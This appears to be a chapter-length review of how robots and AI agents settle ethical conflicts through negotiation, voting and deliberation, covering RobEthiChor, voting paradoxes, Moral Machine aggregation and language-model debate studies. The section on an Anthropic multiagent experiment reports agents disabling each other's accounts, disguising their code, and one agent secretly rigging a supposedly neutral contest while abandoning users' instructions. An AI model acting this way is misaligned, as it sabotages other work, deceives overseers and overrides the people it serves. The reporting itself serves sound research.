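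| | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in agreement | 140 of 180 (77.8%) | 132 of 180 (73.3%) |
| Runs that ended without agreement | 40 | 48 |

A negotiation took 0.672 seconds on average and at most 1.069 seconds. That is quick enough for a lift, but a car at 100 km/h travels nearly 19 metres during an average negotiation.

The four runs for each pair always ended the same way, regardless of which robot represented which persona or which made the first offer. The percentages therefore rest on 45 different cases in each place. Robots reached agreement for 35 pairs at the airport and 33 at the hospital, and the result differed between the two places for 16 pairs. The robots representing the personas Alice and Bob never reached agreement at the airport, unlike in the lift example. At the hospital, Alice went first because Bob's profile favoured people with injuries or medical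 needs.

Every result matched the expected answer, which one researcher had worked out by hand from the profiles and a second had checked. This shows that the software applied its rules correctly. It does not show that the answers were fair or that passengers would accept them, because the researchers wrote both the personas and the expected answers. The agreement rate also depends on how considerate the researchers made the ten personas. The same software would have reached agreement less often with a more selfish group. Memon and colleagues plan to test the method with real users.

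In a separate stress test with random profiles, the robots took much longer to negotiate as the number of true conditions grew. With 100 true conditions each, they averaged 11.5 seconds, or 6.25 seconds when a laptop-class computer negotiated for them. Most of the extra time came from sending offers over the network. No real passenger would have 100 conditions at once, and the personas had eight at most. The team suggests disclosing several conditions per offer, or all of them as a deadline approaches, which would speed up negotiation but reduce privacy.

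### False claims and selfish grades

Alice's robot accepts Bob's claim to be in an emergency without checking it, so Bob would have gone first even if he had lied. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, an earlier paper, found a similar incentive to lie, since agents can strengthen their position by understating what a goal is worth to them. RobEthiChor assumes that the parties cooperate, which is more plausible for two robots from one company than for robots representing two strangers who are both late for a flight.

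Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, adapted the method to a single robot that a second user interrupts while it is serving the first. The robot holds both users' profiles and takes each side in turn. It detects some emergencies with sensors and requires proof of others, such as a boarding pass it can scan. In 90 simulated cases, again involving ten invented users, every outcome matched the answer the researchers expected. A boarding pass can confirm a departure time, but anxiety or pain is much harder to verify, and the researchers leave deliberate deception to future work.

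Users can also gain an advantage without lying, because they know their own conditions when they choose their grades. Reichert and colleagues argue that the method does not favour the user, since each grade applies to everyone with that condition. But Alice could give injuries a 5 and everything else a 1. Her robot would then score Bob's two conditions at 2 in total and hers at 5 or more, so it would never give way to him. If Bob's grades were generous, his robot would give way to her. If they were as selfish as hers, the negotiation would fail and the fallback rule would decide. Someone who cares only about getting the lift therefore never loses by grading selfishly.

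One reply is that generous users get what they asked for, so if Alice wants elderly people to go first, she has no complaint when one does. That seems right for a single lift, but over a year of hospital visits a considerate patient could wait far longer than a selfish one, and may not have expected that when filling in the profile. The company running the robots could make users set their grades long before they knew which conditions they would have. It could also keep a record of who had given way and favour those users next time. RobEthiChor's robots cannot keep this record, because they delete passengers' information after each mission to protect their privacy.

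Two very considerate users raise a different problem. If each user's grades favour the other, each robot is willing to accept, and the one that makes the first good enough offer wins, so the order of speaking could decide the outcome. The order made no difference in the team's tests, possibly because no two of the invented personas were that considerate of each other.

### When the talks fail or never start

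If the robots quit without agreement, they apply a built-in rule such as first come, first served. More than a fifth of the airport runs and more than a quarter of the hospital runs ended this way, so the rule matters. First come, first served is simple, quick and familiar from queues. In the corridor, however, it would let arrival times decide the order and give each organisation a reason to build a faster robot. The designers could choose a better fallback, but they would then again have to decide which moral rule should prevail.

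Emergencies can also override the negotiation at any point, in which case the robot follows the behaviour already programmed into its controller. This is sensible, since negotiating takes time and needs a working network, but it means the method is least likely to be used when the most is at stake. The two rescue robots, for example, would probably follow their built-in rules without exchanging an offer, since a burning building is surely an emergency.

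RobEthiChor also handles only two robots at a time. With three robots, A might give way to B, B to C, and C to A, because each robot uses a different person's grades. Reichert and colleagues suggest holding several two-sided negotiations and combining the results, but have not settled how to combine them. For example, they ask what a robot should do if several people who interrupt it agree on who should go first but the person it is already serving disagrees.

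### When the parties have different ideas of fairness

Two RobEthiChor robots share a protocol and a list of dispositions, but agents trained separately by different companies may have different standards of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when such agents meet.

In their simplest game, two agents each choose option B or option S. If both choose B, the first agent receives 4 and the second receives 1. If both choose S, each receives 2. If they choose differently, both receive nothing. The agents therefore want to agree, but not on the same option. Three familiar standards give three answers:

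- The highest total favours B, with 5 against 4.
- Maximin favours S, because the worse-off agent receives 2 instead of 1.
- The highest product favours tossing a coin that both can see. The expected payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5, while either option alone gives 4.

Each answer rests on a respectable principle, but an agent that maximises the total and an agent that applies maximin will choose different options and both receive nothing. The same could happen in the corridor, where maximising the total favours robot B and maximin favours robot A.

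The game is difficult because it is not symmetric. If one option gave the two agents payoffs of 3 and 2, and the other gave them 2 and 3, a fair coin toss would be the right choice under every impartial standard. Shared standards can also rule out greedy demands in unequal games, leaving only disagreement between reasonable positions. For example, if one option gives payoffs of 15 and 10 and the other gives 1 and 11, the second agent does slightly better under the second option, but that option is not the better one under any impartial standard.

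Stastny and colleagues found that learning methods designed to produce cooperation often failed in games like this. The agents did significantly better when they could switch between several standards and settle on one that both accepted. But an agent that adapts to its partner's standard can end up always adapting, which lets a stubborn partner exploit it, much as a selfish user can exploit a generous one in RobEthiChor. An agent that refuses to adapt avoids this but reaches agreement less often.

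### Ethics by agreement

Nallur and Collier (2019), in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, proposed letting agents work out their standards by dealing with each other repeatedly, instead of bringing standards to the negotiation as all the agents above do. They contrast this with "ethics by design", in which programmers choose a moral theory and build it in. They argue that a designer cannot foresee every way in which machines from different makers will interact, for example in a care home where several specialised robots look after the same residents. Even if each machine behaves well by its own rules, the combined result may be bad.

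The proposal draws on the philosophers David Hume and David Gauthier. Hume held that people learn what is right from the approval and disapproval of others, and Nallur and Collier infer that moral standards arise from social life and differ between societies. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that it can be rational for self-interested parties to accept limits on their conduct if others accept them too. In game theory, returning favours is a stable strategy if the players expect to meet again and can easily monitor each other.

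Nallur and Collier would have software agents play a tournament of different games, such as 100 rounds of one followed by 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents need three abilities:

- They can simulate the consequences of their actions.
- They can recognise each other from one game to the next.
- They can propose a rule of behaviour for a given situation, which the others accept or reject.

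Agents follow the rules they have agreed on. Agents that do badly change their behaviour or drop out, so only rules that benefit the agents that follow them survive. The rules that most agents still follow at the end form the society's ethics.

The main advantage is that the agents could adapt to new situations and changing customs without waiting for a programmer. However, Nallur and Collier reported no results, and they acknowledged the difficulties. Nobody knows in advance which code the agents will adopt, and people might reject even a stable code. The code also depends partly on how well each agent negotiates, so a skilful agent could obtain rules that favour it.

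Nallur and Collier suggest blocking unacceptable codes by making agents unable to express them, but somebody would have to decide which codes those are, which is ethics by design again. The selection process also rewards rules that benefit the agents in the tournament, so a patient with no agent there has no influence on which rules survive. And agents learn such rules from many failures, which is acceptable in a simulated game but not in a burning building. Nallur and Collier intend the tournament as a step before deployment, so its rules would have to carry over to situations that the games only roughly resemble.

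There is now some evidence that agents form rules in this way. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a series of programming tasks with private deadlines and a single shared computer. Before each turn, the agents stated which place in the queue they wanted, for how long, and how many credits they would pay. They could then exchange private messages before voting on the order. The team examined more than 1,500 records from eight models.

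The agents were instructed to set the order mainly by the bids, but they also invented their own rules. Some took turns, returned favours or let an agent close to its deadline go first. One agent gave up an advantage to keep an earlier promise, reasoning that a commitment should hold even when keeping it is a disadvantage. Such lasting arrangements required memory across tasks and appeared mainly in the newest models. Older and smaller models relied on simple conventions, such as letting the shortest job go first.

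Some of the arrangements were unfair, because some agents formed coalitions that gave turns to their partners over outsiders with similar needs. This supports Nallur and Collier's prediction that repeated dealings can produce stable rules, and their worry about which rules those will be. However, the experiment is weak evidence about how robots would learn to share out medical care, because it concerned computing time and the models' training data presumably included a great deal about promises and favours.

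The need for memory is also a practical obstacle. Agents can return favours only if they remember who did them, but RobEthiChor protects its users by discarding such records. Two rescue robots that meet once in a corridor have no past dealings with each other, although the hospital and the fire service they represent might.

### A conflict without an agreed procedure

An experiment by the AI company Anthropic, described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), shows what can happen when agents have no procedure. Researchers started three copies of the same Claude model and told each to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language. At first, the copies had no information about one another. The researchers observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs for each model they tested.

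This was a conflict of tasks rather than a moral dilemma. Nobody's health or safety was at stake, and the agents could have stopped to ask a person what to do. All three were the same model and had the same values, so the conflict came from their instructions.

All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as somebody else's. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out or when all but one gave up. Other runs ended in a truce, in which the agents often apologised, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to step in. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

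More capable agents were not always more peaceful. Mythos models sometimes locked the others out first and made peace afterwards. Anthropic concludes that skill at carrying out tasks and willingness to cooperate are separate qualities. No group of agents in the experiment had a negotiation protocol, so the results cannot show how much one would have helped. They suggest that designers should not count on agents to invent a good procedure during a conflict.

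Several groups of Mythos 5 agents invented a way to settle their disagreement. They agreed to hold a contest to see which programming language made the program run best, and the losers accepted the result. But the agent working in Rust had looked for tests that would seem neutral while still favouring Rust, and had reminded itself not to be seen doing so. The losing agents also abandoned their users' instructions in order to honour an agreement those users had never seen.

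## Voting on moral outcomes

A negotiation fails when neither side will give way. A vote can settle the dispute against the losers' wishes, provided they accepted the procedure beforehand. Designers have to choose who votes and how the votes are aggregated.

### Who gets a vote

The agents themselves can vote on what to do. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2016 proposal by Greene and others in which some agents judge an action by duties and others by consequences or virtues, and a voting rule combines their rankings. Voting is difficult when the possible actions vastly outnumber the agents, as they can. Counting agents also gives odd results, since the two robots in the corridor would tie and the hospital could win the vote by sending a second robot.

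The people affected can vote instead. If each of the four people in the corridor example voted for the order that gave them the better chance of survival, B would go first by three votes to one. Majority voting doesn't account for how much each person stands to gain, so the result would be the same if waiting lowered the three trapped people's chances of survival by only 0.01 each. People in a burning building cannot vote, so designers have to ask people beforehand or predict their votes.

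A single agent can also use voting to combine ethical theories, weighting each theory by the designer's confidence in it. This helps when the designer, or the society the agent works for, cannot settle on one theory.

### Three rules and a cycle

Suppose the hospital, the fire service and the four people's families have one vote each. They choose between A first, B first and the lottery that gives everyone a 0.48 chance of survival.

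| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A first | Lottery | B first |
| Fire service | B first | A first | Lottery |
| Families | Lottery | B first | A first |

The fire service dislikes the lottery because its crews need a fixed order to plan around, and the families like it because it treats everyone equally.

Under majority voting, the voters compare the options in pairs. The hospital and the fire service prefer "A first" to the lottery, the hospital and the families prefer the lottery to "B first", and the fire service and the families prefer "B first" to "A first". Each option loses to another by two votes to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, which can arise even when every voter's own ranking is consistent. If the voters choose between two options and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins.

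The Borda rule gives points for position, here 2 for a first choice, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. Every option scores 3. In approval voting, each voter names all the options they find acceptable, and the option with the most approvals wins. If each voter approves its top two, the options tie again. If the fire service and the families instead approve only their favourites, the lottery wins with two approvals. The result therefore depends on how many options each voter approves.

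The cycle exists because two of the voters care about how the decision is made. Someone who cared only about which robot goes first would rank the lottery between the two fixed orders, since it is a mixture of them. If the fire service and the families both ranked the lottery there and still preferred B first to A first, B first would beat both other options.

Another response to a cycle is to randomise over the options in it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes maximal lotteries, which set the probabilities so that no other option or mixture of options would beat the lottery by majority on average. Here each option gets a probability of one third. One of the options is itself a draw, so A goes first with an overall probability of about 0.47.

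### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the rule cannot remove every problem of this kind. Suppose there are at least three options, voters may rank them in any order, and the rule must turn the rankings into one consistent collective ranking. No rule can then meet all three of these conditions:

- Unanimity: if every voter ranks x above y, the collective ranking does too.
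- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how voters rank x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: no single voter's ranking always prevails.

The Borda rule breaks the second condition. With only the two fixed orders on the ballot, B beats A by 2 points to 1. Adding the lottery produces a tie at 3 points each, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The hospital could therefore gain by proposing a lottery it did not want.

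The theorem still allows fair voting in some cases. With only two options, majority voting meets all three conditions. It also produces a consistent ranking when voters' preferences have enough structure, as they would if everyone put the lottery in the middle. The theorem does not cover rules that choose by lot or rules that use the strength of voters' preferences, although the latter need a common scale. Discussion before the vote can also remove a cycle by changing voters' rankings.

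### Predicting the votes of 1.3 million people

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, designed a system for a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The car cannot ask anyone to vote, so the system predicts how people would. It has four steps:

1. Collect choices. The team used data from Moral Machine, a website where visitors saw two possible accidents and chose which group of characters the car should spare. It had 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people.
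2. Learn a model of each voter. A list of 23 numbers, x, describes each outcome, including how many characters of 20 types die, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. Voter i has a list of weights, βᵢ, and gives the outcome the score βᵢ · x. The model assumes that people usually choose the outcome with the higher score, but are less consistent when the scores are close.
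3. Summarise the models by averaging everyone's weights.
4. Apply a voting rule to the options the car faces.

A property called swap-dominance allows the fourth step to apply a voting rule without counting how many voters hold each possible ranking. Counting could be slow, because ten options can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged.

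Noothigattu and colleagues proved that in their summary model, the option with the highest average score swap-dominates all the others. They also proved that an option that swap-dominates the others is among the winners under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option lose because a voter ranked it higher. The Borda rule qualifies, and so does the Copeland rule, which picks the option that wins the most pairwise majority contests. The car therefore only has to calculate one score per option and choose the option with the highest.

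To test the summary, the team compared its choices in 3,000 dilemmas with the Borda winners calculated from a sample of the individual models. The choices matched in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure how much information is lost by averaging the models, but not how well the models predict people's choices, because there was no real vote on those dilemmas. Visitors made only about 14 comparisons each, fewer than the team tested in a simulation with invented voters. There, models learned from 30 comparisons per voter gave the right winner 84.3% of the time, and models learned from 100 did so 92.4% of the time.

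A later project with a food charity in Pittsburgh used a few dozen well-informed voters, including donors, recipients and volunteers. Many made as many as 100 comparisons, and the models of these voters predicted about 90% of their choices. A small, careful electorate like this seems a better starting point for the hospital and the fire service than visitors to a website.

The Moral Machine system could not handle the corridor case because its outcomes specify who dies but leave out probabilities. The two orders of passing involve the same four people and differ only in their chances. The team acknowledges this gap and also asks whether a car should consider gender and profession at all.

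### What later work added

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) tests how much the result depends on the definition of "better". Under one definition, alternative a is better than alternative b if a majority of voters prefers it. Under the other, a is better if at least as many voters rank it first as rank b first, at least as many rank it in their top two, and so on down the ranking.

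The definitions can lead to different choices. Suppose 11 people vote. Four rank the options a, b, c, two rank them b, a, c, three rank them b, c, a, and two rank them c, a, b. Six of the 11 prefer a to b, and majority voting picks a. But the Borda rule picks b, because five people rank b first and nine rank it in their top two, compared with four and eight for a.

Fioravanti and colleagues proved that many well-known voting rules pick the same option if a model generates the rankings from random scores of certain common kinds, including those that Noothigattu's team used. The choice is also stable, meaning that removing some of the losing options does not change the winner.

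Giving each option a single average score is convenient for a designer, but the resulting agreement comes from the model. The scores rank the options in one order, so a cycle cannot occur. If a program averaged the scores of the hospital, the fire service and the families, their cycle would disappear from the calculation, though all three would still disagree.

Some developers apply a voting rule without deliberately choosing one, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls a "hidden ballot" in the training objective. To train a language model, developers often ask people which of two answers is better and fit one scoring function to all the replies. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, this method ranks the answers in the same order as the Borda rule. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026)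 also draws this connection. If developers first replace each split judgement with the majority's choice, the method ranks them by the Copeland rule instead.

The hidden Borda rule favours answers that most people find tolerable over answers that divide them, but adding near-copies of an existing answer can change its ranking. A worse fault is that when the score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted score can rank x below y even if every person asked preferred x. Noothigattu's method avoids this because it averages the voters' own weights, and if every voter's weights favour x, the average does too.

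### Lies and outvoted minorities

The cycle in the corridor could be the result of a lie that no one could detect from the ballots. Suppose the fire service really ranks B first, then the lottery, then A first. With honest ballots, the lottery beats each fixed order by two votes to one. The fire service creates the cycle by moving the lottery to the bottom of its ballot. If the voters then compare A first with the lottery, and the winner with B first, B goes first.

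Choosing another rule would not solve this. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if three or more options can win and voters may rank them in any order, every rule without randomness either lets one voter always decide or sometimes gives a voter a reason to lie.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied Noothigattu's averaging step in a population of two groups. Everyone in a group has the same weights, and the minority makes up a share α of the population. Each group's weights form an arrow, and the angle θ between the two arrows shows how much the groups disagree. Averaging gives an arrow at an angle φ from the majority's, where

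tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

The minority gets its way in a share φ/θ of the cases the groups dispute. The formula gives these results:

| Minority's share of the population | Disputes it wins if the groups disagree on half of all comparisons | Disputes it wins if they disagree on five-sixths |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 9% |
| 40% | 37% | 26% |

Even when everyone reports their weights honestly, a minority wins less than its share of disputes, and it does worst when the disagreement is widest. If the groups report strategically, the majority can exaggerate its differences from the minority until the average matches its own true weights. Sometimes no stable pair of reports exists, but whenever one does, the majority wins every dispute.

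The model is deliberately simple. Visitors to a website would hardly know enough about each other to exaggerate by the right amount, though a hospital and a fire service that had worked together for years might.

Feffer and colleagues considered two alternatives. Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's reason to lie, but in their model the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Following the view of one randomly chosen voter makes honesty each voter's best strategy and gives the minority influence in exact proportion to its size. In the corridor example, drawing one of the four people would send A first a quarter of the time and give the patient a 0.375 chance of survival. Critics object that this method leaves too much to chance in important decisions.

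A right of veto is another form of protection. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should accept before making a final choice. Under their proportional rule, a group making up a fifth of the voters can block the fifth of the options it likes least, provided all its members find them unacceptable. A stronger version makes it easier to block options with few supporters. It lets the same group block a quarter of the options and requires each accepted option to have the approval of at least half the voters.

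In simulated votes based on survey data, a rule that accepts every option a majority approves let through options that a minority could have blocked with less than its proportional veto. This happened in 37 of 60 votes on kidney allocation but in none of 60 votes based on Moral Machine data, so how much protection a minority needs seems to depend on the question.

Vetoes are better suited to choosing policies than to handling emergencies. If each of the three voters in the corridor case rejected only its last choice, the proportional rule would accept all three options and the stronger version would block all three. A society can reject every proposed policy for driverless cars, but blocking every option doesn't work in the corridor case because one of the robots has to enter.

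### Ethical theories as voters

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) describes a vote among moral theories inside one learning agent. Each theory has a credence, the designer's degree of belief in it, and the credences add up to 1. Adding up the theories' scores directly would give a theory more influence just because its scores are larger numbers, so the paper tests two voting methods that prevent this.

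In Nash voting, each theory gets an equal budget of votes to spend over a series of decisions, and its votes are weighted by the agent's credence in that theory. A program trained to secure the outcomes the theory favours casts its votes. In a simulated trolley problem, the agent followed whichever theory had the higher credence, however many people were on the main track. In a version with three options, the agent almost never chose the compromise, because the theory with higher credence could always outvote the other.

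Variance voting doesn't let theories vote tactically. It puts their scores on a common scale and chooses the option a with the highest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, and Qᵢ(a) is the theory's score for option a. The theory's average score across all the decisions the agent expects to face is μᵢ, and σᵢ measures how widely its scores vary across those decisions. In the simulations, this method found compromises and responded to the number of people at risk.

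We can apply it to the corridor with two theories, one that maximises expected survivors and one that applies maximin to people's chances before any draw. For simplicity, we base the scale on this one decision.

| | A first | Lottery | B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected survivors | 1.8 | 1.92 | 2.0 |
| The same, rescaled | −1.30 | 0.16 | 1.14 |
| Lowest chance of survival | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.2 |
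| The same, rescaled | −0.23 | 1.32 | −1.09 |
| Result with equal credences | −0.76 | 0.74 | 0.02 |

The lottery wins, and B first would win only if the designer's credence in maximising survivors were above about 71%.

But variance voting violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the designer adds a fourth option, in which both robots wait and everybody dies, neither theory would choose it. Yet it widens the range of expected survivors so much that the normalized difference between the lottery and B first becomes very small. B first then wins only if the theory that favors it has a credence of about 94% or more. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in their trolley problem, where adding a "doomsday" option often changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. A programmer who lists the options can therefore affect the outcome without changing the credences.

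Credences may also need to change with the situation. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital during a military blockade. The robot can save either an unconscious patient in one room or scarce insulin in another. Saving the insulin is better only if the blockade continues, which the robot lacks the time and computing power to predict well. They propose giving utilitarianism its usual weight when the robot evaluates the patient's room, but less weight when it evaluates the insulin room.

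This can lead the robot to choose an option that both theories rank lower. Suppose a utilitarian theory scores the insulin room 10 and the patient's room 8, while a duty-based theory scores them 3 and 2. If utilitarianism has a weight of 0.1 for the insulin room and 0.5 for the patient's room, and the duty-based theory has the remaining weight, the totals are 3.7 and 5, so the robot goes to the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and do not think it is necessarily a fault. But the robot's choice would be hard to justify to the public. The robot could instead include its doubts about the blockade in the utilitarian score, without changing the weights.

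### Voting before the emergency

People can vote in advance on the rule the robots will follow, since there is no time to vote while a building burns. Noothigattu's team averaged the voters' weights in advance because a car may have only a split second to decide. They intended the vote as a last resort, for dilemmas that have no technical way out and that the law does not settle. The hospital, the fire service and local residents could vote on rules such as "worst hurt first" and load the winning rule into both robots.

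A vote of this kind has a better claim to legitimacy than a programmer's private choice, because the people who may one day need rescuing can take part. Dong and colleagues assume that legitimacy depends on how well the result represents and respects the views of those affected. Having many voters does not guarantee this. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of how people decide who should receive a kidney, found that participants reasoned in varied ways that the usual models captured poorly. If the model of each person is wrong, the combined result cannot represent them. The study suggests combining interviews with citizens' assemblies.

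Voters also need to see cases like the ones the robots will meet. Someone who approves of "larger group first" in general may not want it to apply when it saves only 0.2 more people on average and leaves a patient with a 0.2 chance. The organisers could put several such cases on the ballot, including the probabilities. If the vote produces a cycle, the voters have time to change the options, vote again or agree on a tie-breaking rule, which two robots at the entrance to the corridor could not do.

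## Deliberation among language-model agents

In deliberation, participants can change each other's minds by giving reasons before they decide, whereas a vote uses their existing rankings. Recent experiments mostly use agents built on language models, which generate text and can therefore state a position, read an objection and answer it. The negotiating robots in the lift could disclose a fact that changed who went first, but neither could argue that the other user's grades were wrong.

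### From separate judgements to a final vote

A full protocol has five steps:

1. Separate judgements: each agent writes down what should happen and why, before it sees any other answer.
2. Exchange of reasons: the agents read each other's statements and reply to them.
3. Revision: each agent restates its position, which it may have changed.
4. Synthesis: a moderator, which can be another language model, reads the final positions and drafts one proposal.
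5. Vote: the agents accept or reject the proposal.

In the corridor example, the hospital's agent would first propose "A first" and the fire service's agent "B first", each to protect its own people. If neither persuades the other, the moderator could propose that B go first while a paramedic treats the patient at the entrance. A vote on a fixed ballot could not have produced this option. But it requires a paramedic, and no moderator can combine "A first" with "B first".

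Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, tested debates among three language-model agents, which spoke for the person making the decision, the person most affected and a third party. A prompt told each agent to say who was deciding, list everyone with a stake, trace the consequences two steps ahead, state what was uncertain and only then commit to an action. The prompt matters because if every agent leaves someone out at first, they may not notice the omission during the debate. In separate tests on everyday dilemmas, four models named no more than one affected party in 15–31% of their answers when told only to think step by step, and in at most 1.2% with the longer prompt.

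The team then compared four designs on five difficult cases, including a hospital short of resources and a whistleblower at a drug company.

| Design | What the agents could do at the end | Debates with full consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed options | Choose an action from a list | 6% |
| Open options | Propose actions of their own | 9% |
| Synthesis presented | Accept it, accept it with changes, or reject it | 0% |
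| Requested changes merged | Accept or reject | 95.1% (78 of 82) |

When the options were left open, the agents proposed new actions in 73% of their final statements. A coherent compromise emerged in 82% of debates, but the agents rarely settled on it by themselves. No agent rejected the moderator's synthesis, but each asked for a different change. The moderator then wrote a second proposal, which addressed nearly all the requests, and asked the agents to accept or reject it.

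### What the 95% measures

The last design changed both the proposal and the ballot. Since no agent had rejected the first synthesis, a yes-or-no vote on that text might also have produced almost full consensus, without any merging. Cooper and Velásquez did not hold such a vote, nor did they test the merged proposal with "accept with changes" still on the ballot. Either test would help show how much of the rise in consensus came from meeting the agents' objections and how much from removing the option they had used to express them.

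The form of the question probably doesn't fully explain why rejections were so rare, because the agents could still say no. They did so in four of 246 votes, always on behalf of the affected person or the third party. Three rejections came in the whistleblower case, where the proposal harmed a senior colleague. The fourth came from an agent speaking for future pedestrians in a case about an engineer of self-driving cars. A hospital could use such rejections to see whose interests a compromise had sacrificed.

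The 95.1% also excludes 18 debates that never produced a synthesis, so the agents reached full consensus in 78 of all 100 debates. On everyday dilemmas, all three agents agreed in 95% of one set of 60 debates but only 52% of another 60, which used other dilemmas and a different moderator. Agents told simply to think step by step agreed in 63% of that second set. The prompt that makes agents consider more people therefore does not always produce more agreement, though the lower agreement may be a strength.

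Cooper and Velásquez treat an agent's acceptance of a proposal as a sign that it has revised its position. Acceptance could equally mean that the agent found the proposal tolerable, or that its model tends to accept proposals. Cooper and Velásquez warn that such convergence "is not stakeholder consent". An agent representing a patient has never met the patient, and the patient has not agreed to anything.

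### Two agents and eight patients

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) makes the stronger claim that discussion can produce fairer results than either participant would have reached alone. In its simulated hospital, eight patients need intensive-care beds, ventilators, two drugs, nursing hours and operations, and there is not enough for everyone. Two agents debate for three rounds, each proposing and defending a complete allocation in every round.

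The first agent follows one of six ethical theories, using a program that retrieves passages from a book or paper on that theory, such as John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. The second agent has either no ethical instructions or a prompt to favour patients who are white, young, male, wealthy or citizens. The team ran 600 debates, one for each combination of 50 patient groups, six theories and two kinds of opponent.

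The main results are separate scores for each agent's final allocation. They include no score for a joint allocation, the first-round proposals or an agent working alone, so they do not test the claim. One score, a maximin measure, is the share of the worst-off patient's needs that an allocation meets. The table gives the averages for the debates in which the first agent followed Rawls, who gave priority to the worst off.

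| Opponent | Score of the Rawlsian agent's final allocation | Score of the opponent's final allocation |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical instructions | 0.668 | 0.371 |
| Biased | 0.593 | 0.061 |

The Rawlsian agent did worse by its own standard when it faced the biased opponent. Chaki and colleagues suggest that it compromised in trying to correct the other agent. If so, the compromise hurt the Rawlsian agent's worst-off patient, and the biased agent still left its own worst-off patient with almost nothing.

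In the debate the paper describes in most detail, discussion made the outcome worse. The first agent's opening proposal stayed within the hospital's supplies and met half of the worst-off patient's needs. By the third round, the two agents agreed on beds, the ventilator and operations, but each had also given various patients more of one drug. Their final allocations used 50 and 53 units of the drug, and the hospital had 45, so neither could be carried out. The worst-off patient's score in the first agent's allocation had also fallen from 0.50 to 0.25.

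Chaki and colleagues present this debate as a negative example. They excluded impossible allocations from their significance tests, so the tests cannot show how common such allocations were. They also scored a need as met if the patient received any amount of the resource, so a token dose scored the same as a full course of treatment.

The debates support the more modest claim that an agent with decent principles can sometimes limit a biased partner. In one example, the biased agent began by giving four patients nothing. After the other agent insisted on their right to surgery and medicine, it offered them small amounts of medicine and nursing, but no surgery. In other debates, the biased agent made no concessions. The team describes the main effect as "mitigation rather than conversion". A hospital would do better to replace a biased agent than to rely on another agent to limit it.

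The team attributes the remaining disagreement to Arrow's theorem, but that theorem does not prevent two agents that can change their rankings from agreeing.

### Training agents to agree, or reporting that they don't

Developers can also train a model to settle disagreements. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, did this by having a model talk to a copy of itself:

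1. The program picks one of 1,100 computer-generated dilemmas and gives the two copies opposing personas, such as one that minimises costs and one that maximises quality.
2. The copies talk for up to seven turns. Another language model judges whether they have agreed on a concrete plan.
3. If they have, one copy writes up the plan and the judge scores it from 0 to 5. If they have not, the score is 0.
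4. The program repeats this to get eight conversations about the same dilemma, then adjusts the model so that messages like those in the higher-scoring conversations become more likely.

The judge scores each plan on "collective agency", an ideal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. During training, the share of conversations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. A different judge model chose the trained model's resolutions over the original model's in 57–63% of comparisons. Training for the same ideal without conversation made the model worse at resolving conflicts than the original, so practice in conversation may have helped, but the team did not test the parts of the training method separately.

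Scoring every failed conversation as 0 teaches the model that any plan the judge values is better than none. This is questionable when the agent represents somebody. The hospital, for example, might want its agent to reject a plan that would abandon its patient, even if no other plan is on offer. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise.

In one of their examples, a client tells a therapist about a serious crime for which somebody else is in prison. As a compromise, the trained model recommends guiding the client to confess voluntarily, which would free the innocent person and keep the therapist's promise of confidentiality. This is a sensible first step, but if the client refuses, the therapist must still choose between keeping that promise and helping the innocent person.

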